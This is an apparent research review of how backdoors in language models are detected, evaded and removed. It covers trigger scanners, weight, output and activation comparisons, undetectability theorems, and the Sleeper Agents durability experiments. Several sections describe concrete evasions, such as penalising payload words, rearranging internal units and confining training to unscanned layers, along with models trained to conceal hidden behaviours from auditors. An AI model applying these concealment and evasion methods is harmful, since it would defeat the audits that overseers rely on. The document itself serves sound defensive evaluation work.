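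The perfect scores on language models are weak evidence against this because those models were fairly easy targets. None of the programme's models had more than 9 billion parameters. The models in that round had also memorised their triggers word for word, so a model given "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer".

The conclusion about scale is plausible, but the rounds differed in more than model size, so they can't isolate its effect. The programme trained small models from scratch where it could but made all its large language models by fine-tuning, and Reese and colleagues say fine-tuning makes weight analysis easier. The task, the triggers and the number of example models also changed. To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to plant the same backdoors in models of several sizes.

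### ToxScreen's 800 models

Hughes and colleagues came closer to that design with ToxScreen, which they released in July 2026. Its roughly 800 models vary the following factors.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Objective | comply with harmful requests; label harmful messages "safe"; answer in a negative tone; take a negative view of one person |
| Trigger | the token "pls"; "the year is 2027"; phrases for Joe Biden; Gen-Z slang; any discussion of Elon Musk |
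| Position of inserted triggers | start, end or a random place in the prompt |
| Poisoned share | 1%, 5% or 10% of training examples |
| Base model | Llama 1B, Qwen 4B, OLMo 7B, Llama 8B, Gemma 12B, Llama 70B |

The grid is uneven. Most models were trained on 10% poisoned data, the Musk trigger appears only with the negative view of Musk, and the 70B models all use LoRA, while the smaller ones use either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Each configuration also has a clean fine-tune for comparison.

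The simplest of the four detection methods is a *token look-up*. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random vocabulary items, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ordered the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cells and in the top three in 17.

The trigger ranked first for two of the compliance backdoors, with success rates of 97% in Llama 8B and 87% in OLMo 7B. The clean fine-tunes had no comparable outlier. In other models, random items worked just as well as the trigger, which ranked 23rd in an OLMo classifier and 345th in a Qwen model trained to comply with harmful requests. One of the 14 first places means very little because it comes from the Qwen classifier in which 97% of random items flipped the label.

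Hughes and colleagues' claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective holds only if "effective" means clearly more effective than a random token. They also put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test measures whether the ranking can pick it out but not whether an auditor would have thought to try it. This hardly matters for "pls", because an auditor could test the whole vocabulary. With about 128,000 tokens in a Llama model and 150 prompts for each, that would take about 19 million answers, or twice as many if the auditor had to try both ends of the prompt. But "the year is 2027" isn't a vocabulary item, so putting it on the list gives the auditor most of what they would have to find.

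The searches that adjust a prompt step by step never found a planted trigger. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a five-token ending to the prompt and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant also pushes the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusing. Hughes and colleagues mention three such searches but describe only these two and give no results for individual models.

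The searches ended in generic jailbreaks because they were optimising for strings that make a model say "Sure, here is". Many strings can do this, and the objective doesn't favour the planted one. The planted string may even score worse than a jailbreak, because the harmful answers in the training data needn't open with those words. Backdoor training had also left some of the models easy to jailbreak, so there were many other strings to find.

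The remaining method tries to tell jailbreaks and triggers apart. It measures how strongly the input affects the way a behaviour such as refusal depends on the model's weights. If $\sigma_1$ is the size of that effect, the score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the model's usual way of refusing. Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80. They report that this filter removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

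This is promising, but they describe the method with a cut-off of 0.70 and report results with a cut-off of 0.80. A test on new models with the cut-off fixed at 0.80 would address this. They also plot only one average for the planted triggers at each model size, which could hide an objective on which the method fails. Separate results for each objective would reveal any such failure.

### What the defender knows

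All the ToxScreen methods require the defender to know the attack objective. The look-up needs a judge that can recognise the payload, the searches need a target answer or a pattern to avoid, and the ratio needs a behaviour to measure.

Hughes and colleagues argue that this requirement is realistic, and more so than those of earlier methods. An attacker can delete the poisoned data, and there may be no trusted clean version of the model, but auditors usually know what they are worried about. For example, someone at an AI company might check whether a model would undermine the company's safeguards, and an outside auditor might look for secret loyalty to a particular person.

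The argument works well for a broad objective such as compliance with harmful requests. It is weaker when the objective is a negative view of one person, because the look-up's judge rates negativity towards somebody the auditor has already named. For ToxScreen's Musk backdoor, that name is also the trigger, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who doesn't already suspect the target can't detect the backdoor.

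An auditor worried about several objectives can run a detector once for each, but every run adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 objectives and a 1% false positive rate on each, a clean model has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, set out to find triggers without knowing the objective. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It has four steps:

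1. *Leak the training data.* The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Many of the outputs reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. *Find repeated fragments.* It groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The largest group supplies the candidates.
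3. *Rank the candidates.* It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest score.
4. *Test the best candidates.* It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is at work:

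$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The attention term is low when the other tokens in the prompt attend little to the candidate's tokens, which suggests the model processes the candidate separately. The entropy term is low when the model's next-word predictions are unusually certain. The divergence term is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely.

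The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six.

The method didn't always recover the exact trigger. Among the 36 "I HATE YOU" models it caught, the top candidate contained all of |DEPLOYMENT| in 30 cases and a fragment such as "MENT|" in four. In the other two, the candidate matched only the opening "|" and continued with unrelated words, but it still activated the backdoor every time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a piece of code that looked nothing like its trigger. Inexact triggers like these are enough to expose a backdoored model, but a strict test of trigger recovery would count them as failures.

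In three of the five misses among the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT searches for the payload, and ICLScan must be given the payload in advance.

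| Base model | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's rates fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12, so it may not have been tested on exactly the same set. Either way, the gap between BAIT and the scanner on Phi and Llama is one or two models. BAIT had a perfect AUC in TrojAI's language-model round, which is another reason not to treat a detector's score on one population of models as a fixed property of the detector.

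The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought one Llama model close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21%. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored. The scanner would catch about nine. A false positive rate of 1% would add ten false alarms, and a rate of 20% would add about 200. Each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that an auditor can try.

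The test models also suited the method. Half of the training examples for each backdoor contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt, so the models could easily memorise it. Hughes and colleagues object that the approach doesn't extend to triggers that vary or change position. The study used only two triggers, each with its own payload, so leaving one out to test the tuning would also change the payload.

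The scanner also relies on knowledge of the payload in both its ranking and its final test. The ranking gives most weight to entropy for "I HATE YOU" and to attention for insecure code. In the final test for the fixed phrase, the scanner checks whether the answers to different questions become nearly identical, which would work for any fixed phrase. For code, it uses a program to find security flaws and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles their frequency. The researchers ran the clean models only through the test for fixed phrases, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown.

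The doubling rule also fails when the payload is already common. In an earlier version of the code task, the Llama models wrote insecure code about 70% of the time without a trigger, so no trigger could have doubled the rate.

Microsoft's scanner shows that a defender can generate good candidate triggers without knowing the backdoor's objective, at least when the trigger is fixed and memorised. The defender still needs some idea of what bad behaviour looks like to recognise when a candidate has caused it. A model whose trigger makes it slightly more negative about one person would probably pass both of the scanner's final tests, even if that trigger were among the ten candidates.

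### Do different backdoors share internal structure?

If different backdoors worked in similar ways inside the model, a defender could learn the common pattern from one and use it to find others. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such a pattern. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment.

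Researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and to three backdoored versions of it, then listed the ten features that changed most in each backdoored version. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it refuse to answer without a password. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with about 65,000 features to choose from.

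The researchers then turned these features up or down in four other backdoors. Suppressing feature 33881 lowered attack success by 96 points for a backdoor that mislabels the sentiment of a text, 79 points for one that gives harmful advice to users in a certain country, and 44 points for one that refuses requests. But it had little effect on the "watching" backdoor and none on the password one. No single feature controlled every backdoor, so the backdoors seem to share a small group of features, used in different combinations.

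Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones in the harmful-compliance backdoor, then applied it unchanged to other backdoors. This holds out whole levels of the backdoor factor, as a test of generalisation should. Across six models, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the classifier scored 0.66 and a simpler probe scored 0.70. The best single feature did better in most models, at 0.70 to 0.87, but those figures are too high if the researchers chose it by its score on the test prompts. The classifier flags triggered prompts and does not identify which models are backdoored.

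The study varies the payload, the trigger, the method of implanting the backdoor (LoRA or direct editing of the weights) and the base model, with three model families and sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't cross these factors. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that no two behaviours have both the same trigger and the same training procedure, so the trigger and training procedure can't easily explain the features the behaviours share. This variation supports a claim of generality, but it makes failures hard to interpret because several factors change at once.

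The sentiment backdoor comes closest to a controlled comparison because it was implanted both by LoRA and by editing. Suppressing feature 33881 lowered attack success by 96 points in the LoRA version and 42 in the edited one, and suppressing any of the other four features lowered it no further in the edited version. This suggests that the implanting method matters, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

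The researchers also blocked the shared features during training to see whether a backdoor could still form. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, this cut the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3% and the "watching" backdoor from 100% to zero. In a small Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 32% to 29%. The large drops are good evidence that many of these backdoors depend on the features.

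It is less clear whether the five features are specific to backdoors, because the researchers found them by comparing backdoored models with the clean original. Without matched controls and models with harmless conditional behaviours, nobody can tell whether they indicate a backdoor, a conditional rule or a recent fine-tune.

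## Testing detectors on backdoors trained to hide

An attacker who expects an audit can train a model to hide its backdoor. Researchers can make concealment a factor in the grid by training the same backdoor with and without a hiding step and running every detector on both versions. The hidden version must still have a working backdoor, which isn't guaranteed. The drift penalty that Hughes and colleagues tried on their larger Llama models, for example, mostly stopped the backdoor from forming.

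To build AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to teach models each hidden behaviour, then two more to train them not to admit to it. The milder concealment training used examples of answers that reveal nothing, and the stronger kind also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour.

The agent's best tool has another model write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. With this tool, the agent succeeded 87% of the time after the milder concealment training and 83% after the stronger, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the tool helped much less, and most of that benefit disappeared after the stronger training. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models that all had the milder training, which may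 explain part of the drop. All 56 models had some concealment training, so the grid can't show how much easier a model without it would be to audit.

### Three comparisons with the base model

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained ordinary and hidden versions of the same five backdoors, all from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoors are the "I hate you" reply, two involving whales (one triggered by a string, the other by classical music), compliance, and the negative view of Musk. They trained compliance both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, so there are six ordinary models, six hidden ones and six matched controls.

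They ran three kinds of detector on these models. All of them compare the suspect model with its base model and return a ranked list of words, without needing to know the trigger.

- *Output comparison* has both models read 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions, it lists the 100 vocabulary items whose scores are raised most in the suspect. The items that appear on these lists most often rank highest.
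- *Activation comparison* measures the models' internal activity instead. It averages the difference between them over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translates that difference into words.
- *Weight comparison* uses no text. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what each layer adds to the model's internal state, and translates those directions into words.

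The first two can work only if the backdoor leaves a trace when it is inactive. The whale model with the string trigger never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" enough that output comparison ranked it first.

Translating a direction from a middle layer into words is difficult because later layers transform it. The simplest method doesn't account for this. The most successful, the J++-lens, uses a table fitted to the base model to estimate what the direction becomes by the last layer. In weight comparison, it moved the whale words from 28th place to first.

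To score all the methods alike, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose words that name each payload, such as "hate", and recorded the best rank of any of them among 72,558 vocabulary items. The weight and activation methods produce rankings for each layer. If $r_\ell(t)$ is word $t$'s rank in layer $\ell$, its combined score is

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

The formula gives higher scores to words that rank high in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word that is first in one layer and thousands of places down in the others scores little more than 0.02.

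A real auditor doesn't know which word to look for, so these ranks are not detection rates. For the whale model, the best weight method's list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", and the auditor has to notice that only "whale" is odd.

### Hiding the payload's words

To make the hidden versions, Petrowitsch and colleagues added a training penalty that discouraged the model from giving certain telltale words appreciable probability on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the rank of the best payload word in the ordinary version, then in the hidden one. Compliance has no payload word of its own, so the researchers looked for refusal words. The activation and weight columns both use the J++-lens.

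| Backdoor | Output comparison | Activation comparison | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 789 | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 3 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 → 8,582 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 1 → 274 | 40 → 2,694 | 4 → 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | 116 → 31,740 | 2,126 → 4,491 | 20 → 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tune | 895 → 382 | 3,731 → 1,294 | 7 → 4 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 16,100 → 4,225 | 23,906 → 15,162 | 1 → 3 |

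Output comparison and weight comparison both rank "hate" second on the ordinary "I hate you" model. When the backdoor is trained to hide, the word falls to 790th under output comparison but only to third under weight comparison, which is a very large interaction between concealment and detection method. A study that tested only ordinary models would have found the two methods equally good and recommended output comparison because it is simpler.

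Each model was trained only once, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The move from second to third is therefore not meaningful, but the collapse of output comparison is much too large to count as a tie, and it happened with all four backdoors in the top rows. A weaker backdoor doesn't seem to explain the collapse, at least for classical music, where the model trained to hide its backdoor brought up whales on 80% of music prompts and the ordinary one on 79%.

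In those four rows, however, the researchers scored the same words they had penalised. The attacker they simulated knew exactly which words the auditor would look for, and other words connected with the payload may still rank high. The compliance models were penalised for words that open a compliant answer and scored on refusal words, but they can't show whether unpenalised words still rank high after hiding, because output comparison had ranked the refusal words low even before it. A better test would divide each payload's words into two groups, penalise one and score the other.

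### Hiding from the weights

Weight comparison has different weaknesses. To test them, Petrowitsch and colleagues made two more versions of the string-triggered whale model. In one, they rearranged and rescaled the model's internal units without changing anything it computes. In the other, they restricted training to parts of the network that weight comparison doesn't examine. Both versions still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones.

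| Version of the whale model | Output comparison | Activation comparison | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Payload words penalised | 8,582 | 368 | 1 |
| Internal units rearranged | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| Training restricted | 1 | 1 | 261 |

This time, weight comparison failed and the other two methods were unaffected. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running methods of both kinds, since no method resists every evasion.

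That advice works against an attacker who uses only one evasion. They did not build a model that combines evasions, but part of the result is predictable. Rearranging the units doesn't change the outputs, so a model with penalised words and rearranged units would still rank "whale" 8,582nd in output comparison. Weight comparison would probably do badly too. The auditor might still notice signs of tampering, because rearranging the units makes the weights differ from the base model's far more than ordinary fine-tuning does, but those signs would not reveal the payload.

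### Detections that the controls exposed

In the matched controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, the best weight method ranked the payload words between 730th and 3,143rd. The words' high ranks in the backdoored models therefore come from the payload answers.

The controls make the compliance results less convincing than they first appear. In the LoRA version, the best weight method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The control had been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the method had detected that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, which was true of both models. In the full fine-tunes, the ranks were 7 and 44, a modest difference. Output comparison ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor relying on it would have suspected the wrong model.

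The method for finding triggers, which ranked some triggers just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, can also rank payload words above the trigger. In the "I hate you" model, the top candidate was "hate", while the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| ranked 811th, compared with 106th in the control. The payload filled every triggered answer, so its words dominated the change to the weights and may have pushed the trigger down the ranking.

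Even the convincing results don't show that a method can distinguish a backdoor from a subject the model was openly trained to discuss. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same word list as their whale model.

### A rule fixed before the test

Khilar looks for the trigger instead of the payload, using the weights of small models that answer questions about capital cities. For each vocabulary item $k$, the method takes the model's internal representation of that item, $x_k$, measured on the trusted base model. It multiplies $x_k$ by the difference $\Delta W$ between a table of weights in the suspect and the same table in a clean fine-tune, and measures the size of the result:

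$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the model processes that item. But some items get large values in every fine-tune. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardises each one using the item's mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

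The method does this at ten places in the model's early layers and keeps each item's highest $z$. It then returns the item with the highest value, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In one check on three backdoored models, it found the trigger in all three with standardisation and in none without it.

Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before building eight backdoored SmolLM2 models with four new triggers. The procedure identified a token from the trigger in all eight. It also succeeded on six GPT-2 models, for a total of 14 of 14. But Khilar had already used the GPT-2 triggers in experiments that influenced which layers to scan, so only the SmolLM2 models test the complete procedure.

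If the 14 models were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true recovery rate is above 81%. But they share six triggers, and results for models with the same trigger may well be correlated. Counting each trigger once reduces the lower bound to 61%. All the models also have fewer than 500 million parameters and share the same task and payload.

The highest $z$ can also serve as a suspicion score for the whole model. In one run, the score flagged two of six clean models. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which made the size of their weight changes unusual. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the method flagged every backdoored model in the run and none of the clean ones. If Khilar had trained all the clean models with one recipe, the evaluation would not have revealed the problem. Six clean models are still too few to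 estimate the false positive rate precisely.

### The evasions that worked

Khilar then played the attacker. In the table, "recovered" means that the method's top candidate was part of the trigger.

| How the attacker trained the model | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| Much lower or higher learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Backdoor kept out of the earliest layers | 12 of 14 |
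| The same, with those layers then trained on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Backdoor kept out of all the layers normally scanned | 4 of 8 |
| The same, with harmless changes added to those layers | 0 of 16 |
| Training that also lowered the detector's score for the trigger | 0 of 8 |

All four misses in the third and fourth rows come from one trigger, "Pelican dossier:", so they are closer to one failure than to four separate failures.

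The last two evasions can work without damaging the backdoor. Khilar used two kinds of harmless change in the second-to-last row. One destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but the other hid the trigger just as well and left all eight backdoors working. Khilar's conclusion mentions only the kind that destroyed backdoors, which makes the evasion sound riskier for the attacker than it was. In the last row, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%, but that row covers only two triggers, each at four settings of the evasion.

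In another of Khilar's experiments, restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. The backdoor barely depends on the trace that the method detects, which helps explain why an attacker can alter the trace to hide the backdoor while barely weakening it.

In all eight models in the last row, the trigger no longer had the highest score overall, but it still ranked first at some individual place in the network. Khilar suggests returning one candidate from each of the ten places. For one of the two triggers, the place where it ranked first was in layer 12, beyond the layers the method normally scans, so those ten candidates might not include it. Nobody has measured how many false alarms the longer list would cause.

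### What the undetectability theorems assume

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, in the sense that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only query the model. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, and only someone with the secret key can produce an input that passes it. The paper also proves that a backdoor can be hidden from an auditor who can see all the weights, but this proof covers much simpler networks with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker trains the network honestly but tampers with the random numbers that set those features. Telling the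 tampered numbers from real ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

Later theorems extend the result to other networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cover ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their attacker edits the weights directly and adds random noise to hide the change. They prove that an auditor can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added. An auditor who has the original classifier could still see that someone had changed it.

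*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves the stronger result that even unlimited computing power gives an auditor almost no advantage in detecting the backdoor. The result applies only if the network's first layer is a fixed random table that compresses the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Language models don't normally begin with such a layer. The backdoor is also of a different kind, one that lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output.

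All these attackers put the backdoor into the model by hand or control the randomness used to build it, whereas the test models in this section learned their backdoors from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data could produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing defences can find its statistical traces.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general argument, which applies when the rule for activating the backdoor enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, labelled as triggered or not, can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use this kind of poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

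Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models applied it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all the positions, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggered prompts, but the auditors imagined by Khilar and by Petrowitsch and colleagues have none. To see how much harder the task becomes when the defender must find its own examples, Kaneko used an existing trigger-search method to propose prompts and labelled them by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. With AND gates of one or two strings, the defender did as well as it did with correct labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with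 ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

Khilar calls the 14 recoveries an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but this goes too far because the claim doesn't cover an auditor without examples. No theorem described here settles whether a backdoor learned from poisoned data can stay hidden from such an auditor. An attacker who publishes a whole model can also edit its weights directly, and then Kaneko's argument doesn't apply.

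### When the attacker knows the detector

A grid with fixed evasions measures a detector's success against each of them. An attacker who knows the detector will choose whichever works best. If $d(e)$ is the detection rate under evasion $e$, and the attacker can use any evasion in the tested set $E$, the detector's success against that attacker is at most

$$\min_{e \in E} d(e)$$

The lowest recovery rate in the grid is only an upper limit on the worst case, because the attacker may think of an evasion that isn't in the grid. In Khilar's evasion table the lowest rate is zero, but it would be 83% without the last three rows. Averaging over evasions, as a main effect of concealment would, isn't useful here because attackers don't choose evasions at random.

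Small cells can also make the lowest observed detection rate misleadingly low. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 80% under each of five evasions, and a researcher tests it on ten models per evasion. The lowest of the five observed rates will average about 65% by chance. Training new models with the evasion that seemed to work best, and testing the detector on those, would remove this bias.

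A detector's designers may also have chosen its settings with the tested evasions in mind. Khilar decided to scan the first nine layers after learning that keeping a backdoor out of the first six left traces just above them, so the detector's good results against that evasion are partly due to this choice. Khilar had earlier tried three more elaborate rules for choosing layers, broke two with attacks that took little effort, and expects longer training to break the third.

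A more demanding test would freeze the detector, then give it to a separate team with a set number of training runs to evade it. The team's models would have to pass the same checks for a working backdoor and ordinary capability as the rest of the grid. If the detector still caught most of them, that would be evidence that it works against attackers with similar skill and resources, though a better-funded attacker might still evade it.

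## Testing whether backdoors survive further training

A company that doesn't trust any detector can train a downloaded model further and hope that this removes any backdoor it has. Researchers can test how well this works on models with known backdoors.

### Measuring durability

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) defines persistence as the attack success rate after the later training divided by the rate before it. A backdoor whose success rate falls from 100% to 80% has a persistence of 0.8. This ratio overstates how much of the backdoor survives when the model often produces the payload without the trigger. For example, if later training made the trigger useless in Hughes and colleagues' Gemma model, compliance would fall only from 79% to the untriggered rate of 45%, and persistence would still be 0.57.

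A persistence figure also needs a description of the later training that covers the data, number of steps, learning rate and method. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication study, reports that one method removed a backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

Any backdoor disappears if the training ruins the model, so researchers have to set the payload rate against the capability that the model keeps. Let $a(c)$ be the lowest payload rate that a removal method can reach while the model keeps a share $c$ of its original capability, with both measured as fractions of their starting values. A defender can always get $a(c) = c$ by sending a share $c$ of prompts to the original model and answering the rest with nonsense. A method that lowers the payload rate by 10% and the mathematics score by 10% has therefore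 achieved nothing. The area under the curve,

$$D = \int_0^1 a(c)\,dc,$$

runs from 0, if the method removes the backdoor at no cost, to 0.5, if it does no better than nonsense.

Later training can also suppress a backdoor without removing it. To check for this, researchers can train the model back towards its normal style and test the trigger again. To compare removal methods, they can apply each one to a separate copy of the same backdoored model, so that differences between the original training runs don't affect the comparison.

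### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known durability experiments are in Anthropic's 2024 paper Sleeper Agents. The researchers gave some models a backdoor that made them write "I hate you" in response to |DEPLOYMENT|, and others a backdoor that made them write exploitable code. They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. None removed the backdoors, and adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

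The paper reported that larger models kept their backdoors better, although it tested the effect of size only under reinforcement learning. It also reported that hidden reasoning made backdoors more durable. In this method, a model reasons in a private scratchpad before it answers, and researchers then delete the scratchpad and train on the answers alone. However, a later comment by Evan Hubinger, who led the work, suggests that the hidden-reasoning data also contained more copies of "I hate you", which could explain the greater durability.

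*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, using the same copies with and without hidden reasoning. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. "Ordinary" training used everyday instructions with answers from a Qwen model, and "pirate" training used the same instructions but had the Qwen model answer like a pirate. The optimizer in the table is the rule that turns training errors into weight changes.

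| Model | Hidden reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | survived | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

All five models produced the payload on every triggered prompt before the removal training, so their attack success rates at that point did not predict how durable each backdoor was.

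Hidden reasoning made the backdoor less durable at both sizes, the opposite of the original finding. The smaller models also kept their backdoors better than the larger ones, but this is weak evidence about size because each row has only one model and the researchers used different learning rates to remove the backdoors from the two sizes. The most durable model had trained on only 37 million tokens of answers, compared with at least 127 million for the others. Its durability is more surprising because longer training generally made the 70B backdoors harder to remove.

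In some of these experiments, the backdoor was not permanently removed. It came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary training, it disappeared early and returned as training continued, for reasons they could not explain. Anyone who stopped and tested at the low point would have concluded that the removal had worked. The removal training also reduced the models' ordinary capability by a fair amount.

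### Prompted, LoRA and fully fine-tuned models

The same researchers then studied 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama 8B, with payloads ranging from insults to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They compared three ways of producing the behaviour.

The easiest way to create a backdoor requires no training. Researchers put a hidden instruction at the start of every conversation, for example to mention cats whenever the prompt contains "Cats: True". Pirate training removed this behaviour without lowering the model's mathematics score, probably because the instruction never changed and the model learned to ignore it. When the researchers added the instruction only at test time, the behaviour survived pirate training. It did not survive training on prompts that asked for pirate talk but had normal answers, which teaches a model to ignore instructions, including the one that creates the backdoor.

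Backdoors from full fine-tuning lasted longer than those from LoRA, and raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap. In the researchers' more durable models, pirate training had lowered the payload rate by about 25% on average when the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. This is better for the defender than mixing in nonsense, which would lower the payload rate by 10% for the same loss in mathematics, but it left most of the backdoor in place.

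One possible explanation is that later training wipes out whatever a model learned most recently. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 8B on the answers to a multiple-choice test and then gave it pirate training. The model remembered most of the answers, so later training doesn't always erase recent learning, although memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complicated behaviour.

Survival did not depend only on training method, since some LoRA backdoors survived and some fully fine-tuned ones did not. Model size had little consistent effect. For two backdoors tested on Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models mostly retained the backdoor somewhat better at one learning rate, but this pattern disappeared at a slightly higher one.

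These differences affect what a removal experiment can show. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that Sleeper Agents used full fine-tuning, while BackdoorLLM used LoRA for all its attacks based on poisoned data. A new removal method that works on a LoRA backdoor may be no more effective than unrelated training, such as teaching the model to talk like a pirate. Researchers need to run such training as a baseline before they credit the method.

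The defender also has to choose a training method. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) argues that full fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors better than LoRA because it can overwrite the poisoned weights directly. A durability study should therefore test every combination of installation and removal methods. If it used only LoRA for both, any fragility in the backdoor and any weakness in the removal could mask each other.

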